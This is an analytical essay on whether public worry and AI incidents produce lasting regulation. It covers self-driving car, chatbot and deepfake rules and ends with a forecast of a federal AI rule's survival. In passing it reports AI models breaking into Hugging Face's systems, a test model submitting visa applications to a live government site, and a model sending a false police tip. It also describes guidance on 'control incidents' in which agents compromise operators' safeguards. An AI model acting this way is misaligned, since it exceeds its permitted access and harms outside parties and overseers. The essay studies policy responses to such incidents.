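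Worries about jobs and electricity bills recur in daily life, even without an AI incident. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Downs thought that public interest fades fastest when a problem hurts only a minority, but a threat to jobs could reach most households, and electricity bills arrive every month. Public support for a regulation based on these worries would not need an incident to last, although an incident might produce a different regulation.

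Fear of self-driving cars fits the first account better. It fell between 2019 and 2022, rose again, and eased from 2023 to 2025, roughly as it would if people were responding to separate events. The extinction series has a similar dip and recovery, but the recovery came in spring 2025, with no prominent incident to explain it, and YouGov linked changing attitudes to the rapid development of AI tools.

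Fear of extinction, as distinct from a general dislike of AI, may have risen sharply in September 2026. YouGov reported growing worry in both its British and American headlines, and 100 million views must have introduced the idea to many people. Measuring the size of such a rise would require repeating the 2023 question word for word, and measuring its half-life would require several more readings after that. Of the general questions, the Reuters/Ipsos one is the best placed because it has recurred since March, but a three-point response is too small to time, since a poll of 1,300 people could not distinguish half of it from zero.

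Politicians who reacted within days of Coxon's post, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the independent Bernie Sanders, were therefore responding to a public that had already largely made up its mind about AI. Before the summer, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. Whether that share has changed matters more for legislation than how many people are worried, because the importance people give an issue tends to fade before their worry does.

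## Laws and rules after AI incidents

Years of public worry about AI had produced few federal rules by the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that even narrow attempts at regulation had failed in Congress. Most binding American rules on AI come from state legislatures and agencies that regulate cars, and several followed harm to one identifiable person.

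### Self-driving cars after Tempe

The first official response to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe came eight days later, when Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, wrote to Uber's chief executive and suspended the company's right to test self-driving cars in the state, according to AZPM's *Gov. Ducey Suspends Uber From Autonomous Testing* (2018). The suspension applied only to Uber. Two months later, Uber said it would not return to Arizona whatever the federal investigation found, as Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported. After that, it made no practical difference whether the suspension stayed in place.

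Rules for the whole industry came much more slowly. The NTSB investigated the crash and found no federal requirements for managing the risks of testing on public roads. Developers could report on their own safety to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, but NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes that these reports were voluntary and that NHTSA did not evaluate them. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists a recommendation to make the reports compulsory before testing.

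By 2025 NHTSA had finalised only one rule on automated vehicle technologies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles*. In July 2026, more than eight years after the crash, the Trump administration was still working on requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on assessing the cars' safety, which would start by asking the public how to assess it.

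Meanwhile, California began allowing tests without a driver on its roads 15 days after the crash, under rules officials had prepared before it.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA imposed one binding duty. On 29 June 2021, three years and three months after the Tempe crash, it ordered named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was switched on. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag opens. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation. The order's stated reason is the rapid development of the technology, so Tempe may have been only a distant cause.

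NHTSA issued the order under an existing law and could withdraw it without asking Congress. In late 2024, Reuters reported that one of President-elect Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing it. The new administration kept the order but exempted some crashes, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). For example, a company usually no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its stationary self-driving car and causes less than $1,000 of damage.

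The order may have survived partly because it requires little work. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the reports, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Wilson's argument about concentrated costs predicts little resistance to a rule with such a small burden. NHTSA received 14 comments on its plan to continue the order in 2026, and most supported a three-year extension.

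The order could also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. The current version lasts three years, until April 2028. Federal agencies also need White House approval to collect information, and companies can ignore a request that lacks it. NHTSA's three-year approval dated from March 2023. The agency published its first notice about a new one two days before the old one was due to expire, and in May 2026 it was asking for a "reinstatement". The reporting duty therefore seems to have had a legal gap of some months, though no official chose this and few people would have noticed.

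NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation. That would make it harder to withdraw, because an agency has to consult the public and give reasons before it repeals a regulation.

### Permits after the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. Twenty-two days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds, including findings that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

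Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. As with Uber in Arizona, the decision applied to one company and lasted because that company gave up.

California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, explains that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The collision that ended the service came less than two months later.

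In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 1777, which lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and lets emergency officials order these cars out of an area. The Assembly paper attributes the law to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, so it cannot be counted as a response to the October collision alone. The DMV published draft regulations in August 2024, revised them several times after public comments, and finished them on 28 April 2026, almost 31 months after the collision.

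California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that tighten supervision but also allow driverless heavy trucks, which the state had banned. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and most must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before moving to the next. They no longer have to report each time a car's self-driving system switches off, but must instead submit data on system failures, hard braking and cars that stop in traffic. The industry has a reason to defend the rules because they also gave it something it wanted.

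The new rules let the DMV limit where and when a company's cars run, and how many, without revoking its permit. Half a year later, it banned the robotaxi company Waymo from California's freeways, effective 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101 and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo says nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car crashed. It can return to the freeways once it shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

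In 2023 the DMV did not restrict Cruise by order until a person was badly hurt, but in 2026 it restricted Waymo after incidents with no reported injuries. Officials may have acted earlier with Waymo because a partial ban is less drastic. A partial ban is also easier to lift, and Waymo has a large business in the state to return to, so its restriction may be much shorter than Cruise's.

Permit decisions are rare compared with crashes. Before acting against Waymo, the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it first allowed self-driving cars on the roads. The Assembly paper counts 1,352 crashes in California among those reported to NHTSA since 2021, though most did little damage and another driver may have been at fault in many.

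### Companion chatbots after the deaths of teenagers

A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company that October. Three months later a California state senator introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, which are systems that can hold a continuing, humanlike relationship with a user. While the legislature was considering the bill, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, 19 months after the Florida death.

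SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a child, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to block sexual content.

California replaced the provisions on children within a year. On 10 September 2026, 17 months after Adam Raine's death, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, along with other bills on children's internet use that Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. A photograph in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a picture of her son at an event with legislators that day.

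The new law is much stricter. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), operators must either determine every user's age or treat everybody as a child. Those that admit children must submit to independent audits and assess the risks before they release a chatbot. If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. Some also depend on age-checking regulations that the state's attorney general has yet to finish.

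Measured as Maltzman and Shipan do, SB 243's rules on children lasted less than a year, although the legislature replaced them with stronger ones.

Other states quickly passed companion chatbot laws, and 12 states had them by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

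Chatbot laws spread faster than breach notification laws did, perhaps because the lawsuits made the deaths national news from the start. Protecting children also appeals to both parties. The 12 states include Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as well as California and New York.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress has passed one important statute on a harm from generative AI. In October 2023 a student at a Texas high school used an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of girls there, and one of the girls and her mother began to campaign for a federal law. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act 19 months later, on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

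The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately, and platforms' duty to remove reported intimate images began a year later, on 19 May 2026. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2, and this support from both parties should protect it when control of Congress changes. Its enforcement is less secure, because the Federal Trade Commission decides which platforms to pursue.

The act also fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Many states already had laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, so legislators could extend a familiar idea to fake ones. They had no comparably settled idea to draw on for AI systems that act outside their operators' control.

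### The federal response in autumn 2026

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from a broader existing bill, so some members already had a proposal ready. The House did not pass it that summer.

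President Trump changed his tone several times in the next few months:

- On 14 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported.
- In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.
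- On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The task force's first important act was to tell developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it did so in the days after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. The task force then asked a senior defence official to design a process for such reports. This demand is weaker than NHTSA's order, which rests on a statute and lists the fines. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored the task force.

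In mid-October, three months after the Hugging Face disclosure, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's safeguards. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an outsider tricked the model into acting, which the guidance treats as a different problem.

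The voluntary October guidance is broader than the binding rule on cars. Under it, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, and find the root cause before restarting a system. They can also share near-misses with the agencies. In 2026, NHTSA refused to require car companies to report near-misses, saying this would add to their burden. Officials can ask for more when companies are free to decline, so the guidance's breadth is little indication of how much of it developers will follow.

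Self-reporting also depends on companies noticing the problem. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. NHTSA's five-day deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, so a similar rule would not have prevented most of that delay.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. After the midterm elections, the newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though the president could still veto it. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, while the ten federal statutes counted earlier took a median of nine and a half months. The lack of a statute by then therefore does not indicate that Congress won't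 act.

Britain has announced plans but has not yet made rules. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles before the dedicated British law that a parliamentary committee called for in September. The G20 cannot make binding law, and its members include the United States, whose president had just opposed robust regulation.

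### Laws that did not follow one incident

Legislators wrote the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI act and California's SB 53 to prevent general risks rather than in response to one event, so these laws offer a comparison with those passed after a specific incident.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect over several years. In November 2025, nine months before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

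Colorado's governor signed a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. Companies had until February 2026 to comply, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed the deadline to the end of June 2026, and it later narrowed the law. Both this law and the AI Act came under pressure in the months before a compliance date, as did the train-braking rule and the Boeing cockpit rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In September 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law, according to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026).

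The main threat to SB 53 is federal action. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though only Congress or the courts can override them. In June 2026 two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also turn some existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

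The chatbot laws seem better protected from being overridden. In his December order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules but exempt those protecting children. Opponents of state regulation evidently did not want to argue against laws named after teenagers who had died.

The chatbot rules grew stricter while the European and Colorado laws lost ground, but this does not by itself show that incidents make laws last longer, because the laws also differ in other ways. The AI Act and Colorado's act cover thousands of companies that use AI in hiring, lending or health care, whereas a chatbot law mainly affects the companies that offer chatbots. Firms also usually press hardest for relief when compliance dates arrive, and nine of the 12 chatbot laws had not reached theirs by the end of 2026.

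### Who can withdraw each rule

In the table, the delay is the time from the incident to the signing or issue of the rule. For the 2023 executive order, it is measured from ChatGPT's release, because no single incident prompted the order.

| Rule | Delay | Binding? | Who can end it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's suspension of Uber | 8 days | Yes, on one company | The governor | No effect since Uber left in 2018 |
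| Federal crash-reporting order | 39 months after Tempe | Yes, on named companies | NHTSA | In force, but lighter since 2025 |
| Suspension of Cruise's permits | 22 days | Yes, on one company | California's DMV | Cruise's service closed |
| California's self-driving rules | Almost 31 months after the Cruise collision | Yes | The DMV, after public consultation | In force, some parts still to start |
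| Take It Down Act | 19 months | Yes | Congress | In force |
| California's SB 243 | 19 months | Yes | State legislature | In force, parts due for replacement |
| Adam's Law | 17 months | Yes, from 2027 | State legislature | Signed, most duties start in July 2027 |
| 2023 executive order on AI | 11 months | Mainly on federal agencies | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Voluntary incident practices | 3 months | No | The agencies | Published in October 2026 |

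Officials who could act alone usually acted first, as the governor of Arizona and the DMV did within weeks. The three statutes took 17 to 19 months, and by then most of an initial shift in opinion would probably have faded. The chatbot laws did not need that shift, because lawsuits and bereaved parents kept the subject in the news.

An official who can issue a rule alone can usually withdraw it alone. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. The crash-reporting order survived the same change of president, although one official could have ended it just as easily. By then companies had been filing reports for more than three years, and NHTSA was using them to open investigations. Biden's order had produced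 less that people outside the government would have missed, and Trump had campaigned against it.

A rule's legal form therefore indicates how easily it can end, but not whether it will. The only two rules that companies never got free of, the Uber and Cruise suspensions, were the easiest kind to lift.

### What the open cases can show

Only one instrument in the table, the 2023 executive order, has been revoked. The others are censored cases, and most are very young. By December 2026, the Take It Down Act and the chatbot laws of New York, California and Hawaii had been in force for a combined total of about four years, and no legislature had repealed any of them. This is weak evidence that such laws last, because even with a yearly repeal risk of 20%, the chance of seeing no repeal in four such years is 0.8^4, or 41%. With a yearly risk of 50%, the chance is still about 6%.

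Weakening also takes longer to appear. None of the ten cases in the earlier table on older technologies came within four years of the incident. Only the AI rules that followed Tempe have reached that age, and the crash-reporting order had been loosened by then. One case cannot establish a rate, but it gives no reason to think that AI rules follow a different pattern.

The table also has the selection problem that Geddes described. It starts from rules and works back to incidents, so it cannot show how many AI incidents led to nothing. California's permit decisions come closest to a proper count, and they suggest that a high share of incidents led to nothing. A fuller count would need a complete list of AI incidents, including those that never made the news. The crash reports and the October guidance are the first American attempts to collect one.

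Several rules will soon reach dates that test whether they last. Nine states' chatbot laws take effect during 2027, most duties under Adam's Law begin that July, and the federal crash-reporting order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it or replaces it with a regulation.

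## Turning the evidence into a forecast for an AI regulation

A forecast for an AI regulation has to use numbers from older technologies and then check whether they apply to AI. Suppose an AI system causes serious, widely reported harm in the United States. How likely is the incident to lead to a binding federal rule that regulators still enforce five years after its adoption?

Officials would have to adopt the rule within two years of the incident. It would then have to escape repeal for five years without losing most of its effect to delays, waivers or weak enforcement. The overall chance is a product:

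P = A × S × E

Here A is the chance of adoption within two years, S is the chance that an adopted rule stays on the books for five years, and E is the chance that a rule still on the books has kept most of its effect.

### A federal statute, step by step

Two counts set rough limits for A. About one in ten of 137 aviation accidents led to a significant change in policy, regulation or technology, however long it took. Nine of 13 famous American incidents (69%) led to a federal statute within two years. The first figure is probably too low for a serious AI incident because many of the accidents were obscure, and the second is too high because it covers only famous incidents. A value of 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%, is a judgement between the two. It is closer to the aviation figure because the main federal response to the Tempe crash was an agency's reporting order, and Congress went years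 without passing a general privacy law after Cambridge Analytica.

For S, the best evidence is the study of federal programmes by Berry, Burden and Howell. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a speaker summarises their finding that in each of its first ten years, a programme has a 1% chance of outright termination and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. State referendums suggest a much lower risk. *How long do policy changes matter?*, an economist's summary of research, covers more than 800 policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Just under 80% of those that passed were in place 100 years later, an average loss of about 0.2% a year. A yearly risk of 3% for a safety statute, with a range from 1% to 5%, rests on a judgement that regulated firms will attack the statute more than most referendum policies are attacked.

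E comes from the case histories. Six of those federal rules stayed on the books for their first five years, or look certain to. The 1,500-hour rule for pilots and the 1996 meat rules kept their force, and the offshore well rule kept about four fifths of its provisions. The other three had little effect after five years. The deadline for train brakes was still two years away, Congress had lifted Boeing's cockpit deadline, and Congress has barred the FDA from enforcing the produce-tracing rule before 2028. That gives a share between a third and a half. These rules are well known because people fought over them, so an ordinary rule should do better. The middle value is 50% and the range is 33% to 75%, though the upper end is a guess.

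The middle values give 20% × 86% × 50%, or about 9%. The table changes only the yearly risk of loss.

| Yearly risk of loss | Statutes left after five years | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 3% | 86% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 33% | 3.3% |

Raising the yearly risk from 3% to 10% cuts the forecast by about a third, while halving the chance of adoption halves it. The forecast is low mainly because most incidents do not lead to a statute. Once Congress has passed one, the forecast rises to 43%.

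The five-year mark is somewhat arbitrary. The train-brake system counts as a failure at five years, but it covered all the required track after 12.

### Agency rules, executive orders and guidance

Agencies can act without a vote in Congress, but they are often slow. Of the seven agency actions in the case histories, three came within two years: the ban on contaminated ground beef, the pipeline reporting order and the limits on helicopters near Washington. The others, including California's self-driving rules and the federal crash-reporting order, took between 31 months and six years. The seven include only cases in which an agency acted, so three in seven is an upper limit on the chance of agency action within two years.

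The three fast agencies also already had power over the activity that went wrong. The federal government has some such power over AI models. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But it has no general safety regulator for AI, so the ranges of 5% to 30% for A and 3% to 10% for the yearly risk are judgements. A new administration can rewrite a regulation without Congress, as one did with the chemical accident rule.

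Presidents can act faster. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 820 forecasters answering *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance for 2026 at 21% in late July, shortly after the Hugging Face incident. At the same rate, the chance over two years would be about two thirds. But many orders only instruct federal agencies, and the site listed a watered-down order among the reasons for lower odds. The chance of an order that puts real duties on developers is 5% to 30%, a range based on judgement.

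An executive order's survival depends heavily on elections, because any five-year period includes at least one presidential inauguration and, as Thrower (2017) notes in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, later administrations can easily change these orders. If the White House changes party half the time, and a new president of the other party revokes a prominent AI order 50% to 100% of the time, then 50% to 75% of such orders survive. Most executive orders are obscure and probably survive more often. In comments on *How long do policy changes matter?*, its author mentions a paper that found lower repeal rates for executive orders than for referendum policies.

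Statutes face a milder version of the same risk. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the number of federal programmes ending rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration, after Republicans had also gained control of the Senate.

Voluntary guidance cannot meet the test because it isn't binding. The table scores it on the weaker test of whether agencies publish it, keep it in place, and get most developers to follow it. Whether most developers follow it is a guess, since no one has measured compliance with the October 2026 practices. Each cell gives low, middle and high values.

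| Legal form | Adopted within two years (A) | On the books five years later (S) | Keeps most of its effect (E) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 / 20 / 40% | 77 / 86 / 95% | 33 / 50 / 75% | 3 / 9 / 29% |
| Agency rule | 5 / 15 / 30% | 59 / 77 / 86% | 33 / 50 / 75% | 1 / 6 / 19% |
| Executive order with duties for developers | 5 / 15 / 30% | 50 / 65 / 75% | 33 / 50 / 75% | 1 / 5 / 17% |
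| Voluntary guidance (not binding) | 50 / 80 / 95% | 59 / 77 / 86% | 10 / 25 / 40% | 3 / 15 / 33% |

The low and high results are extremes, because they require all three numbers to be low or high at once. If Congress, the agencies and the president acted independently, the middle values would give an 18% chance that at least one binding rule works. But the same political mood affects all three, so the chance is between 9% and 18%.

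State laws would raise the estimate. California passed both of its chatbot laws within 19 months of a teenager's death, though a federal law could override such rules.

The forecast of 9% to 18% also includes rules that would have been adopted without the incident, so the incident's contribution is smaller. In the referendum data, just under 40% of the policies that voters narrowly rejected were in place a century later.

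### What others have forecast

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop on whether such an event would change policy. Participants put the chance of American limits on the computing power used to train AI at 30% by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and at 10% otherwise. Five or six people answered a typical question. The bar for a moderate catastrophe was low, since a disaster qualified if it led a head of state or senior minister of one of five major powers to express concern in public.

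A forecast of whether a regulation will be adopted can miss whether it will last. The same workshop gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden's executive order came close to such a requirement within months, but it did not last.

The forecast depends just as much on what counts as a rule. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, the crowd gave a 1% chance to a binding federal AI law before 2026, and none passed. The Take It Down Act became law in 2025, but the question's background note described it as regulating the publication of content, not AI systems. The question also excluded executive orders and agency rules made under existing law.

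The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, in May and June 2026. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% for 2028. These odds are not conditional on an incident, and blocking a single model once would be enough to meet the test, so the chance that a general rule lasts could be much lower. Those who expected a late date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. The June export-control directive did not count, because the models were already public.

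### Why a warning shot may produce a weak or misdirected rule

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, criticises campaigners who expect a disaster to persuade people of their case. People may dispute the cause, companies may suppress the evidence, and the public may draw a different lesson. A comment on Elmore's post quotes the writer Gwern, who said after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023 that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". In a warning shot the worst has, by definition, not happened, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning or a minor bug.

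*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists eight conditions for an effective warning shot. It has to be likely, early enough to allow a response, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development instead of asking for more of it, and a policy has to be ready. An engineered pandemic would be visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped to create it, and governments might want more AI to fight it. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to attribute, but it would most likely lead to more spending on AI for defence.

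By the essay's standard, a successful response would halt the development of superintelligent AI. A law requiring incident reports would fail that standard but pass the test used in the forecast above. These results are compatible because a rule can be binding and last for decades yet leave most of the danger untouched. For example, the 1,500-hour rule followed a crash in which both pilots had far more than 1,500 hours.

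Poor investigation makes a misdirected rule more likely, because legislators who don't know the cause of a harm have to guess at the remedy. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. After a plane crash, by contrast, NTSB investigators publish a probable cause.

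Other writers think governments may not need a disaster to act. *Warning shots* (2026) argues that past accidents are the wrong comparison because politicians could safely wait for them, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, politicians included. Its best example is nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before the first detonation, though it concedes that the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details of disarmament. A reader replied that most people's beliefs respond more to vivid experience than to logic, but that a realistic story might work in place of a real catastrophe.

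If officials came to fear for their own lives, the chance of adoption would be far above 20%, and the older figures would be of little use. President Trump expressed no such fear in his statements in autumn 2026.

### Reasons to expect a shorter life

AI changes faster than aircraft or meat plants, so a rule that sets a threshold for one kind of model can become useless while it is still in force. The referendum study suggests that, because policies last so long, obsolete technology may end their effects more often than politics does. A rule's wording can also weaken it from the start. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the European duty to report serious incidents with the most powerful models depends on one definition whose scope is unclear.

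Legislators can regulate conduct, and a duty to report an incident within five days or to keep logs works for any model. Technical change is therefore a good reason to use 33% for E when a rule depends on a technical threshold, but a weak reason when the rule requires reports or audits.

The AI industry is also rich and organised. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe how tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. They expect similar tactics over AI, and propose that the first rules should make companies produce the evidence. After an incident, it is harder for firms to demand proof that such a harm can happen, but they can still say that its cause is uncertain.

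However, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to let states keep their AI laws, so the side with more money does not always win. The older cases also suggest that firms get deadlines moved more often than laws repealed. A strong industry should therefore lower E more than S.

Rivalry between countries may be a more serious problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. As a simplified example, suppose that leading is worth 100 and following is worth 0, and that whoever leads, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that causes each side a loss of 200. The leader expects 80 and the follower expects −20. If a warning shot then convinces both that the loss would be 400, they expect 60 and −40. Both expect to do worse, but leading is still worth 100 more than following, so their incentive to race is unchanged.

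The warning can speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than it trusts its rival. Suppose each thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if it leads and 15% if its rival does. If the loss from a disaster rises from 200 to 400, the advantage of leading then rises from 120 to 140. The paper's exception is an incident severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, for example by holding developers liable for damage.

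The model treats each country as a single player that cares only about these payoffs, but real officials may be more cautious. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the American national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership. A president in a crisis may choose differently from experts answering a questionnaire. Rivalry matters most for rules that slow development. A reporting duty takes a developer little time, so a government can impose one without falling behind.

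### Reasons to expect a longer life

More incidents could renew attention before it fades. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts put a quarter of that probability before 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 16% by then. Smaller incidents will be more common. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that AI systems have uneven abilities, which makes clumsy, visible failures more likely before a decisive one.

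But people may get used to repeated harm, as they apparently did with Ebola, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicts that gradual increases in cyberattacks will dull the public's reaction. Renewed attention may not help an existing rule last. In the referendum study, policies persisted less when they affected more people directly and had more news coverage beforehand. The explanation that best fits its data is that policies last because political actors stop thinking about them.

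That finding seems to conflict with Wilson's argument that rules erode once the public stops paying attention. Both could hold if inattention protects a rule's text but lets firms weaken its deadlines and enforcement. In that case, fading attention raises S and lowers E. The referendum data cannot test this because they record whether a policy was in place, not how well officials enforced it.

Public support for AI safety standards is broad, but before the summer of 2026 few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Many referendum policies also stayed in place for reasons unrelated to what voters wanted by then. Support should help a proposal pass, especially around an election, but help less after it passes.

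Patashnik argues that new auditors and agencies could defend a rule because their work depends on it. Adam's Law will create work for chatbot auditors, and officials who came to make weekly use of incident reports like those Hoefer describes would miss them if they stopped. The referendum study is evidence against Patashnik's argument, since its author found no sign that policies create their own support over time. But the referendums covered many subjects, and few can have created a new profession.

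On balance these arguments barely change the middle values, but they do support separate estimates for different kinds of rule. For a duty to report or to accept audits, E could reasonably be 60%, and the middle result for a statute would be about 10%. For a limit on the size or abilities of models, rivalry could halve A and obsolescence could lower E to 33%, so the result would be about 3%.

### What to check after an incident

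Page views and the share of people who call AI the top problem will almost certainly fall whatever Congress does, so these declines should not change the estimate. The table lists more informative checks for a federal statute and shows how each would change the starting estimate of a 9% chance of a working rule. Each change is estimated as if nothing else were known, so the changes should not be added together. They are judgements, except for the figures that follow from the delays between incidents and laws.

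| Time since the incident | What to check | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One month | The cause is in dispute, or the company denies that AI was responsible | A falls to 10%, result 4% |
| One month | Members of both parties back a bill that draws on an older proposal | A rises to 30%, result 13% |
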